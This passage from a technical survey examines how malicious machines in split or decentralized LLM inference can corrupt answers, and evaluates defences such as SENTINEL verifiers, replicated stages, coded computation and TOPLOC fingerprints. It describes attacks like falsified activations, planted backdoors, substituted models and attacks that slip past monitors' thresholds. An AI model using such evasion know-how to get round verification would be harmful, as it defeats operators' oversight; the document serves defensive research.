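When eight strangers' machines each run one stage of a model to answer a single query, almost none of the conditions that robust aggregation needs are met. An operator can restore some of them, usually by using more machines or taking more time.

### Nothing to compare and no majority

In a federated round, 20 clients might each propose a change to the same weight, and the server compares the 20 proposals. In a chain, every activation is the only one of its kind. For an input $x$ and eight stages $f_1$ to $f_8$, the output is

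$$y = f_8(f_7(\cdots f_1(x)))$$

Stage 5 could not produce a meaningful result from the median of the activations of stages 3 and 4. The two activations are lists of the same length, so a computer could calculate their median, but it would not be the output of any step in the model. Krum would keep one activation and discard the other seven, although the answer depends on all eight stages.

An honest majority does not help either. If seven of the eight stages are honest, the honest share is 87.5 per cent, more than Krum, the median or Bulyan needs. But the honest stages have no opportunity to outvote the bad one. Those after it process its false activation exactly as they would a true one, and pass the error on to the client.

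An operator can make outputs comparable again by giving several machines the same stage and input, but this takes several times the computation. *VeriLLM* (2025) instead adds separate verifiers that check the work, and does not rely on a trusted majority. The threats it considers include workers that run a smaller model, stop early or pass on made-up activations, as well as verifiers that are lazy or collude.

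### How often a chain contains a malicious machine

If a share $q$ of a large pool of machines is malicious and a scheduler draws $s$ of them at random to form a chain, the probability that the chain contains at least one malicious machine is $1 - (1-q)^s$. With 10 per cent of machines malicious and eight stages, the share of chains exposed is $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$.

| Malicious share of the pool | 4 stages | 8 stages | 16 stages |
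|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |

The same pool would be almost harmless in federated learning. With 20 clients, Krum tolerates up to eight malicious ones. If 10 per cent of the pool is malicious, a random draw of 20 clients includes nine or more malicious ones only about once in 17,000 rounds.

The 57 per cent is the probability that a chain contains at least one malicious machine. The share of wrong answers may be lower, since a malicious machine may behave well most of the time. However, schedulers look for fast chains instead of drawing at random, so an attacker who overstates the speed of its machines can appear in more than 57 per cent of chains. A user who sends ten queries through ten newly drawn chains has a 99.98 per cent chance of meeting at least one malicious machine. If the same chain handles all ten,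 the probability stays at 57 per cent, but any malicious machine in it then handles every query. Running two of the eight stages on the user's own computer reduces the exposure only slightly, to 47 per cent, because the other six still run on strangers' machines.

### No later round corrects the answer

In training, honest clients' later updates tend to undo the error that a robust aggregation rule lets through. In inference, a 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the chain, but later passes do not correct earlier ones. Each pass adds a token permanently, and the next continues from there, with any false keys and values still in the caches. A language model sometimes retracts a mistake in its own text, but the correction would have to pass through the same bad stage.

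Validation is difficult because a person who sends a query, unlike a server with held-out data, usually does not know the right answer and may act on the reply as soon as it appears. A client program that runs commands may delete a file before any check finishes. The client can hold back the reply until the checks are complete, but then the user has to wait.

A client that cannot check an answer can still test the machines that produce it. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that validators send Petals servers requests that look like those of ordinary users, so that a server cannot detect a test and behave well only then. Such tests can expose a server that cheats regularly, but they provide little evidence about one that cheats only on a particular query.

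They are also useful only if a server keeps its identity after it fails. Borzunov and colleagues propose giving people who run servers points that they could spend on faster service or exchange for other rewards. An owner with many points has a reason not to start again under a new name. But the points also create a new motive for fraud, as Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge, because an owner could collect them for layers the server never ran.

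Reputation can also come from other machines' judgements. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, describe a scheme that samples evaluator machines to score candidate answers and combines the scores to decide on rewards. They warn that malicious evaluators can distort the outcome. Scores for the same answer are comparable, so a rule such as the median can combine them, as long as the evaluators are independent. If joining is free, one attacker can register a hundred evaluators. A low score for a finished answer also does not identify which of the eight stages was at fault.

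### Layout and phase

Defences for training fail in split inference because of both the layout and the phase. The devices work one after another on parts of the model, rather than in parallel on copies of it, and they are running inference rather than training.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Horizontal federated learning: robust aggregation applies | Federated inference: robust aggregation applies in part |
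| Serial chain | Pipeline-parallel training: nothing to aggregate between stages, but later steps can repair damage | Split inference: nothing to aggregate between stages, and no later step repairs the answer |

Like split inference, pipeline-parallel training divides a model's layers among a chain of machines, but it does so to train the model. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, the company's account of its own research, reports that an attacker who controls one stage of such a chain can plant a backdoor in the whole model.

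When participants work in sequence, a defender may be unable to compare their submissions even if they all hold the same part of the model. *ZORRO* (2025) deals with split learning, a form of training in which clients take turns. Each client starts from a different checkpoint, the model as the previous client left it, so a defender cannot directly compare what the clients submit.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pluralis Research, is the most detailed study of the serial layout in training. Its main experiments train language models on a grid of machines with 16 stages and eight workers per stage. The eight workers of a stage hold the same layers but process different texts. When they merge their updates to these layers, they are in the same position as federated clients, and Krum or Bulyan can protect that step. These rules cannot protect the activations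 passed between stages, because a stage's eight activations come from eight different texts and their median is not the correct activation for any of them.

This is an argument from structure, but one of their experiments comes close to testing it. They compared each worker's activations with the plain average from a single step and flagged workers whose activations were too far from it. The test caught every malicious worker, but 77 per cent of the workers it flagged were honest, and the trained model was far worse than one trained without an attack. A median might have been a better reference, but the result suggests that one step's activations are too varied to show which worker is cheating.

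### How SENTINEL monitors a training chain

SENTINEL compares a worker's output with recent outputs. It checks both activations and the gradients that stages send backwards during training, which indicate how each activation would have to change to reduce the model's error.

1. The operator places trusted verifiers between the stages, and every activation and gradient passes through one. The verifiers do not repeat the workers' computation, so they need no graphics card. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.15 an hour for a verifier and $1.21 for a worker.

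2. Only honest workers take part in a warm-up, which lasts 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps. During this time each verifier builds a moving average of the activations $h$ from the $d$ workers of its stage:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_t^{(r)}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest step makes up a tenth of the average, and the latest seven steps together make up just over half. Gradients have a separate average, with $\beta = 0.8$.

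3. After the warm-up, the verifier measures how far each new activation or gradient lies from the average. It uses four measures: the mean absolute difference, the squared distance after standardising both lists, the share of numbers whose sign has flipped, and a comparison of the overall distribution of values.

4. The verifier sets the threshold for each measure from recent accepted distances. It finds their median and the gap between the lower and upper quartiles, and flags a worker whose distance differs from the median by more than $k$ times the gap. Suppose the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.2, the median is 1.0 and $k$ is 1.5. The accepted range is then 0.55 to 1.45. The verifier widens or narrows $k$ to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, for example below 1 per cent.

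5. A false activation makes the output of later, honest stages look abnormal too. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore warns the verifiers further along, which stop counting deviations for that batch of texts. The batch continues through the chain. On the way back, the verifiers replace its gradients with the stored average, so the model learns almost nothing from it and the attacker notices nothing.

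6. Five violations lead to a ban, and a deviation more than 100 times the threshold leads to one immediately. After 100 clean steps in a row, the verifier deletes one violation, so that honest workers recover from occasional false alarms.

If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers, it treats this as a change in the data or the model and raises no alarm. This rule depends on an honest majority in every stage, which is harder to get than an honest majority overall. In most experiments the researchers placed two or three malicious workers among the eight in each stage they attacked, which guaranteed an honest majority. They used only honest workers in the first stage and the last two. If each worker in the other 13 stages had independently had a 25 per cent chance of being malicious, at least one stage would have lacked an honest majority 79 per cent of the time.

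Dolatabadi and colleagues do give a formula for random assignment. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the number of malicious workers is at most

$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

For 16 stages of 16 workers each and a probability of 95 per cent, the limit is 19 malicious workers out of 256. For 16 stages of eight workers each, the limit is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee for a grid the size of the one in the main experiment.

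### How well it works in training

Without verification, workers that sent zeros instead of activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76, about what a model would score by giving equal probability to each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens. With SENTINEL, the final loss was 3.81, and the verifiers banned the attackers after six or seven steps on average.

The harder test mixed many kinds of attack, with three malicious workers among the eight in each attacked stage. On a model with 0.6 billion weights and 128 workers, 84 per cent of the workers that SENTINEL flagged were malicious (its precision), and it flagged 92 per cent of the malicious ones (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 87.8 out of 100. The loss was 3.83, against 3.82 without an attack. On the largest model, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, precision was 95 per cent but recall was only 69 per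 cent, for an F1 score of 79.6. The loss was 3.71, against 3.67 without an attack.

Those scores are good, but less uniform than the paper's introduction suggests when it claims F1 scores consistently above 90 per cent. In one series of tests, malicious workers reversed the signs of some of the numbers in their gradients, and SENTINEL flagged none of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks small enough to escape detection do negligible harm, and prove that under certain conditions the damage to the finished model is proportional to the detection threshold. In the worst of the sign tests, however, the final loss was clearly higher, at 3.99 instead of 3.82.

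Alternatively, a second worker can repeat every computation. According to the same paper, this catches every attack but halves training speed, from about 13,000 tokens a second to 6,500.

### SENTINEL's assumptions in live inference

Some of SENTINEL's requirements are easier to meet in inference than in training. A finished model's weights are fixed, so an operator can take as long as necessary to collect reference activations on trusted machines. Other requirements are harder to meet. Verifiers have to receive every activation, and in a public swarm the user has to trust whoever runs them. Verifiers also add delay, which in the earlier example of eight stages with 30 ms network hops could be 210 ms on top of the 320 ms per token if activations pass through a verifier on each of the seven links between stages.

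The rule that treats a deviation as a natural change when more than half of a stage's workers are flagged makes no sense in an ordinary chain, where each stage has only one worker. A single flagged worker would always exceed the threshold, so the verifier would treat every deviation as a natural change.

False alarms also matter more in a live answer, where the client has to decide at once whether to stop, than in training, where a false alarm loses one batch's worth of learning. An answer of 200 tokens from eight stages involves 1,600 activations. SENTINEL aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent on activations in its main training experiment. At that rate, if alarms were independent, about 15 per cent of honest answers would contain at least one. At 1 per cent, practically every honest answer would.

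Training and inference differ most in what happens after a correct alarm. During training, SENTINEL lets a corrupted batch run to the end and only prevents the model from learning from it. In inference, the user receives the result at the end of the chain, so letting a corrupted request finish would give them a corrupted answer. The verifier cannot substitute the average activation either, because it is unrelated to the user's question.

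Even detection becomes less certain in live inference, since a moving average is a good reference only if honest activations resemble it. In the main training setup, each worker processed 12 texts of 1,024 tokens at every step, all from the same large collection. A live chain may handle a recipe, then computer code, then a question in another language, and decoding produces only one token's activation at a time. An activation far from the average could therefore come from an honest device processing an unusual request.

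*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted SENTINEL to inference and included runs in which every worker was honest. It divided each of three language models into five stages, with one worker per stage. It ran each model four times on 30 problems each from tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions, for a total of 360 runs per model.

| Model | Honest runs accepted | Honest runs rejected |
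|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.22% | 87.78% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 28.89% | 71.11% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 97.78% | 2.22% |

On two of the three models, the adapted method rejected most of the honest work. The figure for Qwen slightly overstates acceptance, because four of its 360 runs were too long for the stored references and Shi and colleagues counted them as accepted. Without those four, SENTINEL accepted 40 of 356 runs, or 11.2 per cent. Shi and colleagues checked only the output of the first stage and, if it passed, the output of the last. Checks after the other three stages could only have added rejections.

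The test used an adapted version of SENTINEL, so its results may not fully apply to the original. Shi and colleagues kept the four distance measures and the quartile-based thresholds, but gave each token position its own moving average because queries differ in length. They also froze the averages and thresholds during the test, which switched off the mechanism that widens the accepted range when there are too many false alarms. With that mechanism running, SENTINEL might have accepted more honest runs. The 360 runs per model also used only 90 different prompts, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 360 different prompts.

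The result for Muse-Glimmer shows that moving averages do not always fail on live queries, but it is unclear why this model did so much better than the other two. A high acceptance rate does not prove that a check protects the chain, since a check that accepted everything would score 100 per cent. An operator could widen the thresholds until Qwen's and Gemma's honest runs passed, but a malicious stage could then deviate further from the correct activation without being detected.

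## Ensembles and coded computation, where robust aggregation partly carries over

Robust aggregation needs several submissions that ought to agree, but an ordinary chain produces only one activation at each step. Federated inference provides such submissions because several complete models answer the same query. The operator of a chain can also create comparable results by having several machines run the same stage or by giving them overlapping calculations.

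### Several models, one query

In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first robustness analysis of such ensembles. They consider $n$ clients, such as hospitals, that have each trained a classifier and want to keep it private. A server sends a query $x$ to all of them, and each client $i$ returns a list $h_i(x)$ with one probability for each class. The server usually averages the lists and picks the class with the highest average.

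On each query, an attacker can replace the answers of up to $f$ clients, where $f$ is less than half of $n$, with any other lists of probabilities. It may pick different clients every time, so a record of who misbehaved earlier does not help the server. The quality of an aggregation rule $\psi$ is its robust risk:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in \Gamma_f(x)} \mathbb{1}\{\psi(z) \neq y\}\Big]$$

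Here $y$ is the correct class, and $\Gamma_f(x)$ contains every set of $n$ answers that differs from the honest set in at most $f$ places. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the rule picks a wrong class, so a query counts as an error if at least one permitted attack on it would succeed. Dhasade and colleagues prove that this risk is at most the error of the best rule without an attack, plus the robustness gap, which is the probability that some attack makes the robust rule disagree with that best rule.

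Engineers have studied a similar problem in sensor networks for much longer. Each sensor decides which of several hypotheses fits its measurements, and a central server combines the decisions. According to Yang and colleagues, about half the sensors must be malicious before the server can do no better than guess between two hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, the share can be as high as 90 per cent. An attacker who only wants to change some of the server's decisions needs far fewer malicious sensors.

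### Why a close average can still give the wrong class

In training, robust averaging keeps the server's result close to the honest average. For a classifier this is not enough, as a counterexample from Dhasade and colleagues shows. Suppose three honest models give three classes the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03). Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the server should pick the first class. If an attack moves the server's estimate to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the server picks the second. The distance between the two lists is only

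$$\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$$

No later round corrects the error, so the user simply gets the wrong class.

Whether an attack can change the class depends on two properties of the honest answers. One is the margin, the gap between the two highest average probabilities. The other is the disagreement $\sigma_x$, the standard deviation of the models' probabilities for the class on which they differ most. If the server uses the trimmed mean, no attack can change its choice as long as

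$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sigma_x} > \frac{2\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + 2\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}$$

With 17 clients, four of them malicious, the margin must be at least 5.6 times the disagreement. If the disagreement is 0.1, average probabilities of 0.76 and 0.19 for the top two classes are just far enough apart. If the disagreement is above 0.18, no margin is large enough, because a margin cannot exceed one. With one malicious client, the factor falls to about 1.8. In the counterexample, the disagreement is 0.41 and the margin is 0.01, so the guarantee does not apply.

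The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ensemble may still correctly answer many queries that fail it. The server also cannot measure the margin or the disagreement directly during an attack, since it does not know which answers are honest. But the formula explains when ensembles are fragile. Models trained on dissimilar data disagree more, which makes attacks easier, just as differences among honest clients do in federated training. When Dhasade and colleagues made the clients' data more alike, the ratio of margin to disagreement rose and the error under attack fell.

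### An aggregator trained against attacks

A small neural network can often combine the answers better than an average can, because it can learn which patterns of answers to trust. Dhasade and colleagues use a type called DeepSet:

$$\phi(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \mu\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(z_i)\right)$$

The function $\rho$ converts each client's probabilities into another list of numbers, and $\mu$ converts the average of these lists into final probabilities. Both are two-layer networks. The order of the clients does not affect the result, which simplifies training. With 17 clients and up to four malicious ones, there are 3,213 possible groups of attackers, instead of the 61,489 there would be if order mattered.

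The server trains the aggregator as follows.

1. It takes an example whose class it knows and collects the answers of all clients.
2. It picks up to four clients at random and replaces their answers with random ones. It then adjusts the false answers in 50 small steps, each of which aims to increase the aggregator's error.
3. It repeats this for 300 random choices of clients and keeps the largest error it has found.
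4. It changes the aggregator's weights to reduce that error.

When answering real queries, the server also replaces the average inside the DeepSet formula with the trimmed mean. It keeps the average during training because the extra computation would lengthen an already slow process. Training against attacks took about an hour and a half in each experiment, compared with one to three minutes for training without attacks.

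The method also needs labelled data on the server. Dhasade and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of the training data for this. In practice, such data may be as hard to obtain as the root dataset in *FLTrust*.

### How well the aggregator withstands attack

The main experiment had 17 clients, four of them malicious. The clients classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and sorted news articles from AG-News by topic. The experiment tested six attacks. In the simplest, each malicious client inverts its own answer. Two others put all the probability on the second most likely class, according to either the client's own answer or the server's result. Another two choose the class with the lowest probability in the server's result, or the class least similar to the server's top class. The sixth, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses knowledge of the aggregator to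 optimise all four false answers together, and it was the most damaging attack on the standard rules.

The table gives the lowest accuracy across the attacks, with and without PGD. "Best standard rule" is whichever of the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all answers) did best.

| Dataset | Learned aggregator, no attack | Learned aggregator, six attacks | Best standard rule, six attacks | Learned aggregator, without PGD | Best standard rule, without PGD |
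|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 48.2% | 27.8% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 49.6% | 44.9% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| AG-News | 86.2% | 77.5% | 55.3% | 77.5% | 74.1% |

Against all six attacks, the learned aggregator was 4.7 to 22.2 percentage points more accurate than the best standard rule. But under the worst attack, the server was still wrong slightly more than half the time on both sets of photographs.

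Most of the advantage comes from PGD. Without it, the gains shrink to between 1.4 and 3.4 points, and the best standard rule in all three cases is the median, which needs no training. Training prepares the aggregator for much the same attack as PGD, and Dhasade and colleagues leave PGD out when they compare versions of their aggregator because including it would make the comparison unfair. Protection against PGD is still valuable, since a capable attacker would use the strongest method available. It is less clear how well the aggregator would withstand an equally strong attack of another kind. Accuracy on AG-News did not fall when PGD ran for 150 steps instead of 50, but this tested only a longer run of the same attack.

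The gains also vary with how similar the clients' data are. Across the two other levels of similarity tested, they ranged from 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 to 26.6 on CIFAR-10. With the least similar data, worst-case accuracy was 43.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 59.5 per cent on AG-News.

A deadline is not much of an obstacle here, because the clients compute their answers in parallel and taking the median of 17 answers for a batch of 64 queries took about 0.1 ms. However, every query must run on 17 complete models, and 17 parties can read it.

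The experiments cover only tasks with a single choice among fixed classes. An ensemble that wrote text would have to agree on every token, and each choice would affect the ones after it. If an attack changed 1 per cent of the choices, 87 per cent of 200-token answers would contain at least one changed token. The ensemble could instead compare finished texts, but two correct answers can use quite different words, and there is no way to average them.

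### COPUR and vertical federated learning

An earlier defence, COPUR (2022), aimed to protect answers at inference time in vertical federated learning, as in the example of the bank and the telecom operator. A median is of little use there, because the two firms' intermediate results are not estimates of the same quantity and may look nothing alike even when both firms are honest.

COPUR instead learns how the parties' honest results relate to each other, using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and restore it. When a query arrives, COPUR searches for a plausible set of honest results that differs from the received set for only a few parties. The server then classifies this repaired set.

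In the tests by Dhasade and colleagues, COPUR did well without an attack, reaching 73.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 70.5 for their own aggregator. Under attack it often failed. It works on raw scores, which can be arbitrarily large, whereas probabilities cannot exceed one. When malicious clients inverted their scores and multiplied them by 16, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to the level of random guessing. It held up better on CIFAR-100 when attackers promoted the runner-up class. Every client in these tests classified the whole picture or text, which is not the setting COPUR was designed for. The results show that it is a poor choice for an ordinary ensemble, but they are weaker evidence about cases such as a bank and a telecom operator that score a borrower together.

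### Copies of each stage

In a chain, the operator can give three machines the same stage and the same input. Honest machines then return the same activation, apart from small rounding differences between types of hardware, so a majority vote or a median removes one false result. Robust aggregation works best when honest submissions differ this little.

The protection is weaker than it might seem, because every stage needs its own honest majority. If 10 per cent of machines are malicious and the operator assigns them at random, the probability that at least two of three are malicious is

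$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

With eight stages, about 20 per cent of chains ($1 - 0.972^8$) have a malicious majority in at least one stage, compared with 57 per cent without copies.

| Copies per stage | Stages with a malicious majority | Chains with at least one such stage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57.0% | 1× |
| 3 | 2.8% | 20.3% | 3× |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.6% | 5× |
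| 7 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 7× |

The vote has to take place after each stage. Suppose the operator runs three separate chains of eight machines and compares only their final answers. Each chain has a 57 per cent chance of containing a malicious machine, so there is a 60 per cent chance that at least two of the three contain one. If the malicious machines agree on a false answer, the vote is slightly less reliable than a single chain without a vote.

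Voting after each stage needs no trusted vote counter, because each of the three machines in the next stage can receive all three activations and take the majority itself. This means sending nine activations between two stages instead of one. Waiting times grow much less than computation, because the three copies run in parallel and a machine can continue once two matching activations arrive. Memory use triples along with computation, because each copy has to store the stage's weights and its part of the key-value cache.

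Copies are better at detecting errors than at correcting them. If the operator accepts an activation only when all three machines agree, a false one gets through only if all three are malicious, which is the case in at least one stage of 0.8 per cent of chains. But 92 per cent of all chains contain at least one malicious machine among the 24, and any such machine can force a repeat or prevent an answer. Two copies need less computation but leave 7.7 per cent of chains open to an undetected error.

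All these figures assume that machines turn malicious independently and that the operator assigns them at random. A person who registers many machines and overstates their speed could fill all three places in a stage. Copies also reduce privacy, because 24 strangers' machines see the user's activations instead of eight.

### Coded computation for linear steps

Coded computation gives each worker a different calculation and uses the mathematical relationships between the results to find errors. This takes less computation than having several workers repeat each calculation. *Secure Coded Cooperative Computation at the Heterogeneous Edge against Byzantine Attacks* (Keshtkarjahromi, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example. A server has to multiply a large matrix $A$ by a vector $x$, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. It splits $A$ into an upper half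 $A_1$ and a lower half $A_2$. One worker computes $A_1x$, another $A_2x$, and a third $(A_1 + A_2)x$. The server can work out any one result from the other two, so it does not have to wait for a slow worker.

The same redundancy exposes a false result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the three correct results are the single numbers 5, 7 and 12. If the second worker returns 9, the server can detect an error because 5 + 9 is not 12, but it cannot tell which worker is wrong. Now add a fourth worker that computes $(A_1 + 2A_2)x$ and returns 19. The results 5, 12 and 19 are consistent with each other, and no other three of the four are. If only one result is false, it must therefore be the second worker's, and the other three imply that the correct value is 7.

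These four tasks, each half the size of the original, take twice the original computation. Three copies of each half would take three times the original. In general, a server that splits a matrix into $k$ parts needs $k + 2f$ tasks to correct $f$ false results. With ten parts, 16 tasks correct up to three errors at 1.6 times the original computation. If 10 per cent of workers are malicious, more than three of the 16 workers are malicious in 6.8 per cent of cases. Making three copies of each of the ten parts takes nearly twice as much computation as the 16 tasks and fails in 25 per cent of cases.

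Keshtkarjahromi and colleagues reduce the overhead further with a special hash function that lets the server check a result without repeating the multiplication. The server can then treat a false result as a missing one, which takes one extra task to replace instead of two. Their method applies only to linear functions.

Some coded schemes do not protect against false results. Schlegel, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Coded Mobile Edge Computing for Low-Latency Distributed Inference*, use the redundancy to hide a user's data and to avoid waiting for slow servers. In a scenario with nine servers, their scheme was 8 per cent faster than an earlier one without privacy protection. They assume that the servers are honest but curious, so a server that returned false numbers would corrupt the answer.

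### Why nonlinear layers are harder

A neural network applies nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications, after which the relationships between coded results no longer hold. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two workers apply it to 3 and −5, they get 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A third worker that applies it to the sum of the inputs, −2, gets 0. A server that expected the third worker's result to equal the sum of the other two would wrongly flag an honest worker.

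The server could correct the results after every linear step and compute the nonlinear function itself. That takes at least one exchange of messages per layer. With 96 layers and 30 ms for a message in each direction, the exchanges alone would take nearly six seconds per token.

If the function is a polynomial, Lagrange coded computing can correct errors without these interruptions. The server takes a batch of $K$ queries and draws a mathematical curve through them. Each worker runs the whole function on a different point of the curve, which is a blend of the queries. The server fits a second curve through the results and reads off the answers to the original queries. For a function of degree $d$, this takes

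$$N = d(K - 1) + 1 + 2f$$

workers. With ten queries, a function of degree 2 and one malicious worker, 21 workers are enough, whereas three copies of each query would take 30. At degree 3 the saving disappears. The degree also multiplies from layer to layer, so eight layers of degree 2 have a combined degree of 256 and need 2,307 workers. ReLU is not a polynomial at all, and Borah and Harshan (2026), in *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms*, point out that approximating such functions typically requires a high degree. They consider polynomial codes unsuitable for many machine-learning tasks on small and medium-sized systems.

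Recent schemes therefore accept approximate answers. Berrut approximated coded computing replaces the polynomials with ratios of polynomials, which can follow any reasonably smooth function, but its original form handles only slow workers. In 2022, ApproxIFER added a way to find and discard false results, provided the server knows in advance how many there are. Borah and Harshan choose different points on the curve, so that the results nearly form a known error-correcting code. Their server can then repair false results instead of discarding them, which leaves more points for the final curve. In their own experiments, this gave more accurate answers than ApproxIFER.

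In *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026), the server fits a smooth curve to all the results and penalises sharp bends, so a few false points cannot pull the curve far. The server does not try to find the malicious workers, which makes the method closer to robust averaging than error correction is. With $q$ malicious workers out of $N$, the squared error is at most of the order of $(q/N)^{6/5}$, a rate that *General Coded Computing* (2025) had already reported. Doubling $N$ with $q$ fixed cuts this bound by a factor of about 2.3. If a fixed share of workers is malicious, however, some error remains no matter how many workers the server adds, as with the trimmed mean in training.

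The experiments by Moradi and colleagues confirmed that the error falls at least as fast as the theory predicts. But they tested LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits from 1998, on batches of ten images. They measured the squared error of the output probabilities, not how often the chosen class changed, so the counterexample of the three models applies too. Their method also requires the maximum number of malicious workers to be known in advance, and they leave the combination of slow and malicious workers to future research.

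These schemes would be much harder to apply to large language models. The model has not been trained on blends of ten prompts, and its output may not vary smoothly from one blend to the next. Each worker also runs the whole function, which is impossible if the model is too large for one machine. An operator could code each stage separately, but the approximation errors of eight stages would build up. A person who asks a single question also has nothing to blend it with. For $K = 1$ and one malicious worker, the Lagrange formula gives three workers, all with the same input, which is the same as running three copies and taking a vote.

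## Checking the work of untrusted devices

Voting among copies multiplies the computation needed for every answer by the number of copies. It can take less computation to have one machine do each piece of work and another check all or a sample of the answers. The checker can repeat the calculation and compare results, but two honest machines often get slightly different numbers.

### Why honest machines disagree

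Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a processor adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds after each addition. If it starts with 256 + 1, it gets 257, rounds this to 256, adds the other 1 and ends up at 256 again. If it starts with 1 + 1, it gets 2 and then 258. A correctly working processor can produce either result. Processors often keep extra digits while they add, which makes such differences smaller but does not remove them.

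*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order of the additions depends on the type of graphics card, the software and how many other queries the machine is processing. A tiny difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores, after which the texts diverge. The paper cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times. It produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the token with the highest score.

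He also showed that software written to add numbers in a fixed order gives identical results, as long as the model, the software and the device stay the same. A checker can then require an exact match. Strangers' machines rarely have the same graphics cards, so a check on them has to allow some numerical difference, called its tolerance.

Rounding theory provides an upper limit for this difference. If a machine adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and gets $\hat{s}$ instead of the exact sum $s$, then approximately

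$$|\hat{s} - s| \;\le\; (n-1)\, u \sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers, the error can reach 0.024 per cent of the sum of their sizes. Real errors are usually much smaller, because some roundings go up and others down. If they were random, the error would grow with the square root of $n$, by a factor of 64 here instead of 4,095. A tolerance set at the theoretical limit never rejects honest work, but it gives a cheat a lot of room. One measured from honest runs is tighter, but it may wrongly reject a type of machine that nobody has measured.

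### Accepting honest work and blaming the right device

Shi and colleagues define two properties that a check of a chain should have. The check is complete if it accepts with high probability whenever all devices did their work faithfully. It is sound if, whenever one device deviates, it rejects the run and names that device. Rejecting the run without naming a device, or naming an honest one, counts as a failure.

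The second half of soundness matters because an operator who acts on a wrong accusation excludes an honest machine and leaves the malicious one in the pool, where it can spoil the next query. Completeness and soundness also conflict, because a wider tolerance makes a check more complete but less sound. Shi and colleagues observe that existing methods usually favour completeness.

The limit on what counts as honest variation is partly a choice. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching between two ordinary software packages changed the results about as much as storing the key-value cache in 8-bit numbers, a shortcut that saves memory. They judged this difference too large to tolerate and left the second package out of their main definition of honest runs. An operator who accepted both packages would also have to accept the shortcut.

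### TOPLOC's fingerprints

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run. For 32 tokens of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint instead of the whole activations, which would take up 262 KB.

1. Once every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the activation of the last hidden layer and finds its 128 largest values.
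2. It encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Two more bytes hold a number needed to decode the positions.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. Because it already has all the tokens, it can process them together in a single prefill instead of generating them one by one.
4. The verifier compares its own values with those in the fingerprint. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For bf16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the rest differ by more than 10 units on average or have a median difference above 8.

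Large values make good fingerprints because rounding affects them less. Small ones often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. In 2,000 queries, the exponents matched exactly for 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 values.

Honest runs on different graphics cards and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When the provider secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even just to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. With a different model, at least 125 did. Ong and colleagues report that the check never flagged an honest run or missed a changed prompt or model. Part of this result was guaranteed, because they chose the limits after analysing some of the same honest runs, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

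The method detects small changes less reliably. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation, and expect slight changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect. The fingerprint also shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the claimed model over it. This weakness is smaller in a chain like that of Petals, because the client picks each token itself from the last activation it receives.

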